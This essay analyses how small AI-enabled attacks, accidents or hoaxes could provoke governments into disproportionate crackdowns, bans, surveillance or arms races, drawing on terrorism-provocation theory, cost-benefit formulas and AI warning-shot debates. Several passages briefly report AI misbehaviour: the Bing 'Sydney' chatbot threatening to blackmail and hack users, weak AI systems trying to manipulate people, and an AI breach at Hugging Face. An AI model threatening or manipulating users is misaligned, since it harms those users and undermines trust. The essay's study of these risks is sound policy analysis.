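# How small AI-enabled attacks could provoke disproportionate and harmful state responses

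## What provocation is, and when a response is disproportionate

In the study of political violence, provocation is an attack meant to draw a response that harms the responder, or helps the attacker, more than the attack itself does. It suits weak groups because a few dozen people cannot beat an army, but they may be able to push a government into a self-damaging or cruel response that does most of the harm. The idea is more than a hundred years old, as Forest notes in *Terrorism and Overreaction* (2024), and most writing on it concerns bombings, shootings and kidnappings. With artificial intelligence, the question is whether a small attack, accident or hoax involving an AI system could lead a government into crackdowns, surveillance, bans or an arms race that do more harm than they prevent.

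In the basic sequence of provocation, a weak actor attacks, the state responds, and the response changes an audience's mind about the state. In Northern Ireland in 1971, for example, the Irish Republican Army (IRA) was escalating a violent campaign to end British rule. In August, the Northern Irish government began to intern suspects, holding them without trial. *The Strategy of Terrorism* (Neumann and Smith, 2008) reports that the police worked from outdated files while the IRA's leaders escaped over the border. By mid-December the authorities had interned 1,590 people, of whom they eventually charged 18 with a crime. Moderate Catholic parties, the audience in this case, turned against the government, and a rent strike paralysed the province. Conflict deaths rose from 25 in the six months before internment to 185 in the six months after, but the violence was already growing, so the whole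 rise can't be attributed to internment.

The Brazilian communist Carlos Marighella (1969) recommended this sequence in his manual for urban guerrillas. In the chapter *Popular Support*, he predicted that house searches, closed streets and the arrest of innocent people would make city life "unbearable", and that the public would blame the government for the violence.

### Provocation among the strategies of terrorism

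Provocation is one of several things a terrorist group may be trying to do. Kydd and Walter (2006), in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, treat terrorism as costly signalling, a way of convincing an audience of something that words alone could not, because a bluffer would not pay the price. They distinguish five strategies:

- Attrition: the group shows the enemy that it can go on imposing costs until the enemy gives up a policy.
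- Intimidation: the group shows the population that it can punish disobedience and that the government cannot stop it.
- Provocation: the group goads the enemy into indiscriminate violence, which drives the population towards the group.
- Spoiling: the group attacks while peace is in prospect, so that the enemy stops trusting the moderates on the group's own side.
- Outbidding: the group uses violence to convince its public that it has more resolve than its rivals.

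Provocation works on people who are unsure what kind of government they have, most of whom are less hostile to the state than the terrorists are. If the government could have targeted only the culprits but hits whole neighbourhoods, these people learn that it cares little about them. Kydd and Walter conclude that the strategy works only against a government capable of "middling levels of brutality", because a government willing to commit genocide would destroy the people whose support the group wants, and one wholly bound by law would never retaliate indiscriminately. They think the best response is to strike only the attackers and their immediate backers, which takes good intelligence.

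Kydd and Walter use "provocation" only for responses that hurt civilians. The wider definition also covers other ways a government can harm itself, such as spending too much or banning something useful. Kydd and Walter classify that harm as attrition, and warn that the more the United States spends on counterterrorism of doubtful value, the better an attrition strategy works. They think the attacks of September 11, 2001 were probably both attrition and provocation. For AI, this kind of harm may matter at least as much as harm to civilians, since a rushed ban or a monitoring scheme can do a great deal of harm without physically hurting anyone.

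A government can also lose support by holding back, if its anxiety about overreacting makes it look helpless. Neumann and Smith call this "power deflation". One of their examples is the Finsbury Park mosque in London, a known centre of extremist recruitment that the authorities long left alone because they feared a backlash. A useful measure of overreaction must therefore be able to show that a response was too weak as well as too strong.

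### Measuring a response

People often call a response disproportionate when it is much bigger than the attack. That comparison is a poor guide, because no response can undo an attack that has already happened. What a response can change is the harm still to come. A disproportionate response, then, is one whose total cost exceeds the harm it can reasonably promise to prevent:

C > Δp × L

Here C is the cost of the response over a period such as a year, Δp is the fall in the probability of an attack over the same period, and L is the loss if an attack occurs.

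Suppose that someone uses AI to knock out a regional payment network for a day, causing $50 million in damage. The government considers a monitoring scheme, costing $2 billion a year, to prevent a worse attack that would cause $10 billion in damage. Its analysts estimate that the scheme would reduce the yearly chance of such an attack from 10 percent to 6 percent. The scheme would prevent 0.04 × $10 billion, or $400 million, of expected damage a year. It would be disproportionate because it would cost five times as much as the damage it is expected to prevent.

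The $50 million is not part of that calculation. The first attack matters only for what analysts learn from it about the next one. If they concluded that the yearly chance of the worse attack was 50 percent, and the scheme still removed two fifths of that risk, the expected saving would be $2 billion and the scheme would break even. It would also break even at the original probabilities if the worse attack would cost $50 billion. Two people who agree on the formula and the price of the scheme can therefore still disagree about whether to build it, because they estimate the probability or the damage differently.

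In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) calculate the benefit of a security measure as the probability of a successful attack, times the loss, times the proportion by which the measure reduces the risk. A measure can reduce the risk by preventing attacks or by making them less harmful. Mueller and Stewart compare this to a dangerous bend in a road, where warning signs make accidents rarer and a crash barrier makes them less severe. When nobody knows the probability of an attack, analysts can use the break-even test associated with Mueller and Stewart, which rearranges the formula to find how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to cover its cost.

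Their real case was American spending on homeland security, which by 2009 had risen by about $75 billion a year since the September 11 attacks. They assumed that the extra money had cut the risk by 45 percent, a figure they chose to favour the spending. For the loss they took $100 million, a high estimate for a small successful attack like the car bombing that failed in Times Square in 2010. The break-even point is:

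$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

That is the number of attacks that would have to occur each year without the new measures, more than four a day. The measures would stop 45 percent of them, or about 750, which at $100 million each comes to $75 billion. The 45 percent figure is generous, but it barely affects the conclusion, because even if the measures removed all of the risk, the spending would be justified only if there would otherwise be 750 attacks a year.

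The size of the loss matters far more. If each attack causes a loss of $1 billion, the threshold falls to 167 attacks a year. At $5 billion, an upper limit for attacks like the London bombings of 2005, it falls to 33. For attacks on the scale of September 11, which Mueller and Stewart put at $200 billion, it is about one a year, and for a $5 trillion nuclear attack on Grand Central Terminal in New York, it is one every thirty years. Someone who thinks a catastrophe of that size is at all likely can therefore accept these calculations and still defend the spending. Mueller and Stewart reply that the money should then go to preventing nuclear terrorism specifically, because most of it now goes to protection against much smaller attacks.

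They give a similar answer for an attack that sets off an expensive war like the one in Iraq. If the war counts among the attack's losses, a large security budget starts to look worthwhile, but they conclude that the remedy is to restrain overreaction.

The same test can be applied using lives saved. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, values each life saved at $15 million, a figure from a study for the Department of Homeland Security. At that value, the $72 billion that the US government spent on domestic counterterrorism in 2016 would be worthwhile if it prevented about 4,800 deaths a year. Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since the September 11 attacks. Those deaths occurred with the defences in place, so they don't show how many there would have been without them. Still, to justify the spending by this test, the defences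 would have to prevent deaths every year on a scale that the country had seen only in the September 11 attacks.

Costs are easy to understate. Mueller and Stewart's $75 billion figure excludes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the time that passengers lose in airport queues, and an estimated 500 extra road deaths a year among people who drive short distances to avoid those queues. Lost privacy and lost trust in government also belong in C, though they have no agreed price. A judgment about a whole budget may not hold for every item in it. Mueller and Stewart think that hardened cockpit doors may well pay for themselves and that air marshals do not.

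If a provocation succeeds and the response wins recruits for the attackers, another attack becomes more likely. Δp is then negative, and the response is disproportionate even if it does little other harm. Indiscriminate responses, which affect many people who had no part in the attack, are the most likely to win recruits. But "indiscriminate" and "disproportionate" mean different things. A security rule that slightly inconveniences every bank customer is indiscriminate but may prevent more harm than it causes, while a strike that hits only the guilty can still be disproportionate if it starts a ruinous war.

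### Kinds of AI incident and kinds of response

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or helps someone cause it, or in which people believe that it did. Some incidents are deliberate attacks, such as when a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers. Others are accidents, in which an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) does damage nobody intended. Still others are faked or staged to mislead people, and these are called false flags if the aim is to blame someone else.

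In the first days, a government may not know which of these it faces. Attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an attack and with what confidence, is slow, and the public may blame someone before it is complete. This problem predates AI. In May 1957, the Algerian independence movement, the FLN, killed 300 men from a village near Melouza for supporting a rival group, then blamed the French. Neumann and Smith report that most Algerians believed the FLN, despite overwhelming photographic evidence against it, because they already thought the French capable of such a massacre.

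Governments can respond in four broad ways. They can launch a security crackdown, with arrests, raids and detention, as in Northern Ireland. They can expand surveillance, watching more people or watching them more closely, in the hope of catching the next attacker early. They can control the technology through measures such as licences, bans, export restrictions and penalties for particular companies. They can also escalate militarily, either by using force against whoever they hold responsible or, more slowly, by racing to build more powerful AI or weapons before a rival does.

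Controls on the technology are the response most specific to AI, and in the United States the rules on how far they may go are unsettled. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, finds few clear limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies. Noble and McSherry (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst, citing the Pentagon's actions against the AI developer Anthropic. Both organisations campaign against state overreach, so their criticism is to be expected, but it does suggest that a government acting hastily after an incident would face few constraints.

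Overreaction can also follow an accident. In the first half of November 2026, outages hit American banks, airlines and Microsoft's email service. On Fox News, the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, blamed superintelligence ("I believe that it's the SI"), as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought the outages were probably unrelated. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that sources in banking and at the National Security Agency told Congress that defensive updates caused the trouble. AI models had been finding serious security flaws, and organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could take. If those sources are right, there was no attack, and the damage came from a hurried defence.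 The hurry may still have been worth it, since the flaws were real.

An accident can also lead to misguided policy. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson of a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes.

There are three main views on how governments would or should respond to a small AI incident. One is that governments will overreact, because frightened voters want visible action and officials fear being blamed for the next attack. Another is that governments will do too little, even after a serious incident. The third is that a strong response to a small attack can be right, because the attack may reveal a danger far larger than the damage it did.

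## The view that governments will overreact

People who hold this view think the most dangerous part of a small attack is the government's reaction. Three years after the September 11 attacks, the Cato Institute published the blunt argument that terrorism generally does little damage and that the harm very often comes from "hasty, ill-considered, and overwrought reactions". Applied to AI, the view is that a government shaken by a modest incident will adopt measures that prevent little and do more harm than the incident did.

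If that is right, it is strange that governments do what their attackers want, since the theory of provocation has been in print for decades and Marighella even published his plan. Blankenship (2018), in *When Do States Take the Bait?*, pointed out that almost nobody had studied why they do. He argues that states with little bureaucratic capacity are more prone to repression after an attack. A police force that cannot identify the culprits may see no alternative to punishing the district they came from. This does not explain why strong states, which have better options, sometimes don't use them.

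### Why a blunt response can look attractive

Provocation requires a government capable of some brutality, but such a government can still choose a precise response. Kydd and Walter give two reasons why it might not.

One reason a government may choose a blunt response is that it may work. If a large military operation removes a group's leaders and most of its operatives, terrorism may stop or fall sharply, even though the operation turns some moderates into enemies. The operation may also deter other groups that are considering a campaign. A government that reasons this way knows the attack may be meant to provoke it, but expects its response to do more good than harm. If it has counted all the harms and is right, its response is not disproportionate.

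The other reason is domestic politics. After an attack, voters want their government to act, but they don't see many of the more precise methods, such as infiltrating a terrorist cell or sharing intelligence with another country. Democratic leaders may therefore choose public and less precise measures to prove that they are doing enough, which is why Kydd and Walter think democracies may be easier to provoke than dictatorships.

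In *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (2007), the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita modelled voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. He divided counterterrorism into measures that voters can see, each aimed at one kind of attack, and general measures that they can't see. Airport screening, which voters can see, makes hijacking harder, but the terrorists can bomb a train instead. An informer inside the group is a general measure, and might give away either plan. Since voters can reward only what they see, a government that wants their support has a reason to spend too much on screening and too little on informers.

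After an AI incident, governments would face the same temptation to favor measures that voters can see, such as a ban, a raid on a company or a new licensing law, even if engineers repairing software or inspectors testing a model in private would do more good.

Public pressure can also reduce security even when nobody is misinformed and everyone wants the same thing. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* models a government, a minority community and a typical voter, all of whom want to prevent terrorism. Prevention depends on both the government's own measures and the community's cooperation. The more the voter cares about terrorism, the more the government intensifies its own measures. The community then cooperates less, which may reduce security overall. The government might do better by promising in advance to hold back, but electoral pressure makes that promise hard to keep.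 With AI, governments could lose the cooperation of the companies and researchers who discover dangerous failures. These groups would probably report less if they expected every report to bring a ban or a raid.

How much pressure a government feels may depend on its politics. Kydd and Walter expect hard-line governments to feel the most, because their supporters demand action. But they concede that dovish governments could feel more, since a dovish leader may need to look tough, while a hawk can credibly say that quiet methods are working. They think the United States was "ripe for provocation" in September 2001 because it had a new and hawkish administration and its intelligence was too weak for a precise response. In a videotape from November 2004, Osama bin Laden said that it had been "easy for us to provoke this administration". A boast made three years later is weak evidence of what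 he planned in 2001, but it does show that he counted the American response as a success.

### Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson's model

These arguments explain why a government might choose the blunt response, but not why that choice would help the attackers. Lake (2002), in *Rational Extremism*, argued that extremists use terror to provoke a disproportionate response, which radicalises moderates and drives them towards the terrorists. Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson (2007), in *The Propaganda of the Deed*, built a formal model of how this could happen and when it would fail.

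The players are an extremist faction, a government and the population that the extremists claim to represent. The extremists first decide whether to attack. If they do, the government chooses between a response targeted at the attackers and one that also harms the people around them. The population does not know how much the government cares about its welfare, so it uses the response as evidence when deciding whether to support the extremists or a more moderate faction.

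An indiscriminate response can help the extremists in two ways. It can damage the economy, and Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson argue that lower prosperity helps extremists compete with moderates. It can also lower people's opinion of the government by leading them to think the government could have spared them but chose not to.

Some invented numbers show how the second effect works. Suppose people think there is a 30 percent chance that their government is indifferent to them. An indifferent government would respond indiscriminately 80 percent of the time. A government that cares would do so 20 percent of the time, by mistake or because it saw no other way to prevent the next attack. After an indiscriminate response, the probability that the government is indifferent becomes:

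(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

People's suspicion of the government rises from 30 percent to 63 percent. After a targeted response, the same calculation shows suspicion falling to about 10 percent, so the attack improves the government's reputation.

For the extremists, then, attacking is a gamble. With these numbers, the chance of an indiscriminate response is 38 percent. Suppose such a response would bring them 1,000 new supporters and a targeted one would lose them 300. On average they would gain:

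0.38 × 1,000 − 0.62 × 300 = 194 supporters

The attack is worthwhile to the attackers if they value those 194 supporters more than the money they spend and the members they lose to arrest or death. If the chance of an indiscriminate response were below about 23 percent, they would lose supporters on average, and the attack would make no sense as a provocation. Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson also conclude that provoking a government can win public support but may not. They note that support for terrorist groups has risen after some campaigns of violence and fallen after others.

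People's inferences also depend on what the government was able to do. If everyone knows that the police have no informers and that any government would have had to respond the same way, people learn nothing about the government's motives from an indiscriminate response. Suspicion stays at 30 percent, and only the economic damage can help the extremists. This complicates Blankenship's argument, because weak states may be the most likely to respond indiscriminately, but their citizens have less reason to see such a response as a sign of indifference.

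In this model, a rational government can still give the attackers what they want. It may care little about the people it hurts, or it may care but think the gain in security is worth the resentment. In a news release from Washington University in St. Louis, where he then worked, Bueno de Mesquita said, "Security is determined not only by physical facts, but also by perceptions." A government needs methods that reduce the threat without suggesting that it doesn't care about the population, which he thought was especially hard when terrorists live within an ethnic or religious enclave.

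The model applies only when a population might change sides, so it fits only some AI incidents. A person who uses AI to disrupt a payment system may not claim to represent anyone. The nearest equivalent to such a population might be software developers. If one criminal misused a freely downloadable AI model and the government banned all such models, neutral developers might decide that the government had wanted control all along. They could become less willing to help the authorities, but few would join the criminal. For most AI incidents, the more likely danger is that the government harms its own country with a bad policy.

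### Preventing attacks or preventing blame

A government can do that kind of harm without being brutal, if its officials are worried about their jobs. Schneier (2011), in *The Dilemma of Counterterrorism Policy*, writes that any institution whose task is to prevent terrorism must choose between doing its best to prevent attacks and doing its best to avoid blame for them. These aims often call for different policies, because the public reacts much more strongly to a successful attack than to an unnecessary precaution. Everyone hears about a successful attack and asks who failed to stop it. An unnecessary precaution is hard to recognize because nothing happens, which is also the result when a precaution works. Its cost is spread over millions of taxpayers, few of whom will ever look into it.

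Consider again the $2 billion monitoring scheme that costs five times as much as the damage it prevents, by reducing the yearly chance of an attack from 10 percent to 6 percent. Now suppose that the minister in charge thinks mainly of her career. An attack that happened when she had done nothing would cost her office and reputation, a loss that she values at $5 million. If it happened despite the scheme, she could at least show that she had acted, and her loss would be $1 million. Complaints about the cost of the scheme would do her $20,000 worth of harm. Her expected losses each year are:

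Without the scheme: 0.10 × $5 million = $500,000

With the scheme: 0.06 × $1 million + $20,000 = $80,000

The scheme leaves her $420,000 better off. She would still benefit from it if it prevented no attacks, since her expected loss would then be $120,000. For her to reject the partly effective scheme, voters would have to punish her for the waste 22 times as severely as they do.

These numbers are invented, but there is evidence for part of the argument. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, first asked 60 students how the Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Fifty-five percent said the department should balance the likelihood of attacks against their consequences, and only 1 percent said it should concentrate on the attacks for which the public would blame it most.

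People did not follow that principle when they judged particular attacks. In one study, 111 Princeton students said how much they would blame the government for failing to stop attacks on buildings, bridges and stations. On a scale from 0 to 6, they gave an average of 3.5 for a hijacked aeroplane and 2.9 for a truck bomb, although they thought terrorists were more likely to use the truck. The researchers had told half of the students that each attack would kill about 50 people and the other half that it would kill about 300, but this made no difference to their answers.

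McGraw and colleagues then surveyed members of the Decision Analysis Society, who are familiar with formal methods for weighing risks. Some rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 possible attacks, and the others rated how likely each attack was. All of them then rated what priority each attack should have in the budget. Priority had an average correlation of 0.63 with blame, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.23 with likelihood. Rating blame first may have led people to consider it when setting priorities, but rating likelihood first had much less effect. These correlations don't establish causation, and a further study suggested that both blame and budget priority follow from how severe and upsetting an attack would be.

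Explaining the odds to the public may not free an official from this dilemma. After September 11, President Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, both said that nobody could have predicted such an attack. In their last study, McGraw and colleagues found that respondents who saw a ranking of how likely each attack was gave the more likely attacks a higher priority in the budget, though the groups were small and the change was barely statistically significant. The ranking had no effect on how much other respondents would blame the government if an attack occurred. An official could therefore persuade voters to accept a sensible budget and still lose her job if an unlikely attack occurred.

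None of these studies measured how severely people judge an official who wastes money on precautions. That half of the blame argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about which losses voters notice. The studies also measured what members of the public and risk professionals said about hypothetical attacks, so they show what pressure officials might face but not how officials respond to it. If the argument holds for AI, we would expect officials to overspend on the AI attacks people find most upsetting, and fear of blame would give them little reason to prevent attacks that are likely but unremarkable.

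### The argument from Iraq

Fear of blame explains why officials would do too much about the last attack, but not why they would respond to one danger by attacking another. The best-known recent case of this is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (2025), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that something similar could happen with AI. He says he is no expert on the war, but his argument depends mainly on well-known facts.

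From 1997, members of the Project for the New American Century, a think tank, argued that the United States should overthrow Saddam Hussein, Iraq's dictator. They had little success at first. George W. Bush ran for president promising a "humble" foreign policy and took office with a divided staff. Vice President Cheney and Defense Secretary Rumsfeld wanted to use American power to topple hostile regimes. Secretary of State Powell was cautious, and National Security Advisor Rice concentrated on Russia and China. Nobody dominated, and Shlegeris thinks this government would never have invaded Iraq without the September 11 attacks.

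Iraq had no part in the September 11 attacks, though Bush kept asking whether it did. But the attacks seemed to confirm the general view of Cheney's faction that hostile states were a danger to Americans. Cheney was also thinking about worse attacks. Wargames had suggested that terrorists could kill millions of people by releasing smallpox in an American city, and Iraq had once made chemical and biological weapons. The administration wrongly convinced itself and much of the country that Iraq still had them.

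Shlegeris concludes that a shock can give power to a faction that already has a plan, if the shock seems to confirm the faction's worldview, and that the resulting policy may have little to do with the event itself. For example, if someone used AI to cause a disaster, people who worry mainly about AI systems taking control from humans might gain influence, then choose bad policies or carry them out badly. Shlegeris works on the risk of AI takeover himself, so he is partly warning people who share his concern.

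He also thinks that elites drove the decision, since the public did not call for an invasion of Iraq until the administration began to argue for one. A reader who voted in 2004 remembers the mood differently, and writes in a comment on Shlegeris's essay that Americans wanted revenge after September 11 and had not caught bin Laden. The two accounts are compatible, since public anger may have allowed the government to attack somebody, while the faction with a plan chose Iraq.

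Another commenter asks why that target was not Saudi Arabia, the home of 15 of the 19 hijackers. The suggested answer is that nobody had a plan to invade it, because losing Saudi oil would have wrecked the American economy. If so, the best guide to a government's response may be the proposals that its factions have already written and could carry out without too much harm to the country. For AI, those might include licensing laws, limits on freely available models or wider monitoring of AI use. An incident could revive any of these proposals, whether or not the proposal would have prevented it.

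The Iraq war is weaker evidence about small attacks. It shows that a state can aim its response at the wrong target, but it followed the September 11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people, so it is little help in judging whether a minor incident would be enough to provoke a response. A series of incidents might be enough. One of the commenters recalls that the anthrax letters of 2001 and the Washington sniper shootings of 2002, which killed far fewer people, made September 11 look like the start of a trend and so gave the White House more freedom to act. But both came after September 11, and nobody knows how much they would have mattered without it.

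The Iraq war is also relevant to the claim that officials rarely suffer politically for overreacting. Shlegeris notes that the war eventually hurt politicians who had supported it, such as Hillary Clinton, and helped opponents such as Barack Obama. But Bush won re-election in 2004, when it was already fairly clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, so the voters' backlash came too late to affect him.

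One objection is that people wanted revenge after September 11 because someone had attacked them, whereas an AI accident would have no attacker. Shlegeris himself points out that September 11 made governments more afraid of larger attacks than Covid or the Spanish flu made them of worse pandemics. Someone he consulted attributed this to people reacting differently to disease than to other threats. If people react to an AI accident more as they would to an epidemic than to an attack, there may be little pressure to retaliate.

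But politicians can give the public someone to blame. Polls showed that most Americans came to believe that Saddam Hussein was involved in September 11. One of the commenters recalls that the administration never explicitly claimed this but kept mentioning the two together. A government could likewise blame the company that built a faulty AI model or the country it came from. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against expecting military retaliation, which needs an enemy, than against expecting bans and surveillance, which a government can justify after an accident by promising to prevent another.

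### Who might want to provoke, and what they would gain

A deliberate provocation, unlike an accident, requires someone who wants the government to overreact. There is good evidence that such people exist, but much weaker evidence that they would use AI to provoke an overreaction.

Terrorist groups have the best-documented motive for provoking an overreaction. Bin Laden said in 2004 that al-Qaida was continuing "to make America bleed to the point of bankruptcy", and an expensive response would serve that purpose. An overreaction may also bring groups recruits. An article for Political Violence at a Glance suggests that extremists choose the targets, timing and size of their attacks partly to radicalise moderates and so keep up their numbers. The Basque separatist group ETA benefited in this way when the Spanish government answered its attacks with years of repression against the Basque community.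 Kydd and Walter report that the repression turned many Basques against Madrid, including people who did not condone the attacks.

Those groups used bombs and guns, so the idea that a similar group would choose AI is conjecture. AI would also suit some of its aims better than others. An AI-assisted attack on banks might frighten a government into spending billions on defences of doubtful value, as bin Laden would have wished. But such an attack would be a poor way to win recruits, because strict new rules for AI companies would not make the people the group claims to represent feel persecuted.

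Anti-technology extremists could gain more directly. A severe restriction on AI is close to what they want, so a provocation could serve their aims without radicalising anyone. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995, and in his manifesto he urged opponents of technology to increase the stress and instability of industrial society. But a licensing law would not have satisfied him, because he thought reform was useless and wanted the whole system to collapse. The claim that someone with his views would use AI to cause a disaster, in the hope of getting AI banned, is an inference from what that person would gain.

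Such extremists might also benefit if the police responded to an attack by treating all critics of AI as suspects. Many of these critics are peaceful, and some might conclude that lawful protest was pointless. This would be the process in Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson's model, with AI's critics as the population whose support the extremists want.

Rival states could also gain if a government crippled its own AI industry after an incident. Or a state might want to provoke a war between two of its rivals, which is known as a catalytic war. States have tried to manipulate each other with small attacks before. In 1954 agents of Israeli military intelligence planted bombs at American and British sites in Egypt, hoping that Egyptians would be blamed and that Britain would then keep its troops at the Suez Canal. Egypt caught them, and the plan failed. The idea that a state would stage an AI incident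 for such a purpose remains conjecture.

There is some evidence that the anger such a plan relies on is real. *Coercion and Provocation*, a study of relations between states, notes that threats and force should weaken a country's resolve, because they raise the harm it can expect from a dispute, yet often seem to strengthen it. Its survey experiments found strong evidence that this strengthening happens, and weaker evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation are the reasons. A state that hoped to direct this anger at someone else would have to stay hidden, because a victim that discovered who was responsible would see that state as a new enemy and strongly want to hit back.

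## The view that governments will do too little

A provocation fails if the government barely reacts, and many people who worry about AI expect that. They think attention to an incident will fade while the danger behind it remains. By the cost test, a government does too little when it rejects a measure that would prevent more harm than it costs.

Much of the disagreement is about warning shots, or incidents short of catastrophe that reveal a larger danger. Optimists hope a warning shot would be a focusing event, a sudden, visible shock that lets a government pass policies opponents had blocked. Sceptics think most people would miss the warning or learn the wrong lesson from it.

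### A conclusion, not an observation

In February 2023 Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot sometimes took on a persona called Sydney, which declared its love for users or threatened them. *Bing's threats are a warning shot* quotes one reply: "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". That post and another, *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, presented the episode as a warning about AI in general, but Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, treated it as a bug to patch.

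In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern argues that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. Soldiers at a checkpoint aim to miss when they fire a warning shot, and if they kill the driver, nobody calls it a warning. A true warning shot therefore does no harm, which lets anyone who wants to infer that there was never any danger. People who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot haven't specified what evidence would convince them, because they will call an event a warning shot only if it convinces them.

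Early failures are also likely to look silly. A weak AI system that tries to manipulate people will do it badly, and they will laugh, as they would at a small child who threatened to kill them. Adults can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has that assurance about AI models. Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, became a source of jokes and memes. Gwern thinks Microsoft's patches hid the underlying problems without fixing any of them.

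The same thing happens before industrial accidents. After an explosion at a steel plant, investigators usually find that staff had noticed a string of earlier faults. Nothing terrible followed the first few, and staff had reasons to keep working, so they came to regard the faults as normal, which engineers call the normalisation of deviance.

Gwern's definition is narrower than the usual one, which matters for small attacks. If someone uses AI to knock out a payment network for a day, nobody can deny that it happened, but people can still argue about what it means. If the meaning depends on the observer, people can read too much into the event as well as too little. A government's response is therefore hard to predict, and the argument gives a reason to expect inaction only if people also have an incentive to ignore the attack.

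### What an incident would have to do

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development reject the hope that a small disaster will persuade people to support one. Suppose an AI system in charge of intensive-care equipment caused several thousand deaths. Reports would emerge one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and a bereaved family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. These campaigners conclude that people will recognise a warning only if they already understand the danger, so campaigners have to explain it to them before a disaster happens.

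Researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all humans, have turned similar doubts into a list of conditions that a successful warning shot would have to meet:

- Likely: the incident is plausible, given what is known now.
- Timely: it happens while there is still time to prevent something worse.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: it happens quickly enough that people don't get used to it.
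- Unexpected: it goes well beyond what people already thought possible.
- Attribution: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- Backlash: it turns people against further AI development.
- Available response: a worked-out policy already has advocates in a position to push it.

The last condition depends on politics more than on the incident, so they left it out of the grading. On the others they graded several kinds of incident as pass, uncertain or fail. None was a clear success:

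| Kind of incident | Main strengths | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic started with AI's help | Visceral, sudden, unexpected | Timely, attribution, backlash |
| AI in military command systems | Likely (already in use) | Visceral, sudden, backlash |
| Armed robots used against civilians | Likely, timely, visceral | Sudden, attribution, backlash |
| Much better software for military drones | Likely | Visceral, unexpected, backlash |
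| AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure | Visceral, attribution | Sudden, unexpected, backlash |

A pandemic would be horrifying, but it might be impossible to prove that AI had helped cause it. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. People would also want AI's help in finding a vaccine. Covid killed 15 to 35 million people, yet governments have since done surprisingly little of the obvious preparation, such as stockpiling protective equipment.

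The public notices some cyberattacks on infrastructure much more than others. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the outage drew little attention outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and the queues at petrol stations became national news. Even a very visible attack might lead people to demand more AI, since AI is also useful for defence. Anthropic made that argument in 2025, after it disrupted a hacking campaign that relied on its model, Claude.

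This test is demanding because an incident passes only if it leads to restraints on the most advanced AI. A government could still overreact to an incident that fails. If a rival state used AI to attack a power grid, the public would probably be angry at the rival. If the government then responded with a military strike or a crash programme to build AI weapons, the attack would count as a failed warning shot, but the response could still be disproportionate. The grades are therefore evidence that governments may not restrain AI, but much weaker evidence that they will not overreact.

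### The argument from interest

A government that fears losing a technology race has a further reason to play down an incident. Suppose a licensing scheme for AI would cost a country $4 billion a year and prevent $6 billion of expected damage, so it is worth having. But the country's leaders also think it would slow their companies while a rival's carried on, and they value that loss at $5 billion. They therefore see a total cost of $9 billion and reject the scheme. If the rival adopted the same scheme at the same time, the $5 billion loss would disappear and the country would be $2 billion better off. Without an agreement, neither country wants to adopt the scheme first.

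Leaders in that position would want voters to think the incident was minor, because frightened voters might demand the scheme anyway. They would seldom need to lie, since Gwern's argument implies that they could choose the milder of two plausible readings of the incident.

The American debate in the autumn of 2026 fits this account fairly well. After several AI executives called for slower development, Mok (2026) wrote in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that the argument was as much about competition with China and an impasse in Washington as about ignorance of AI. China dismissed the appeal as a "Cold War tactic", and TechRadar asked experts about that charge in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were still pressing the administration to make safety standards and independent tests mandatory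 (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

A government in an AI race would gain from playing down an accident at one of its own companies, but it might also gain from exaggerating an attack that it could blame on a rival's model. Leaders may also act without any disaster if they think a technology threatens them personally. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

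### Lawson on the "day after"

AI companies are preparing for a much stronger reaction. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), a report for Axios, describes how executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms have been privately working through scenarios for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Curi writes that the companies know regulation has no chance of passing now, but want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe.

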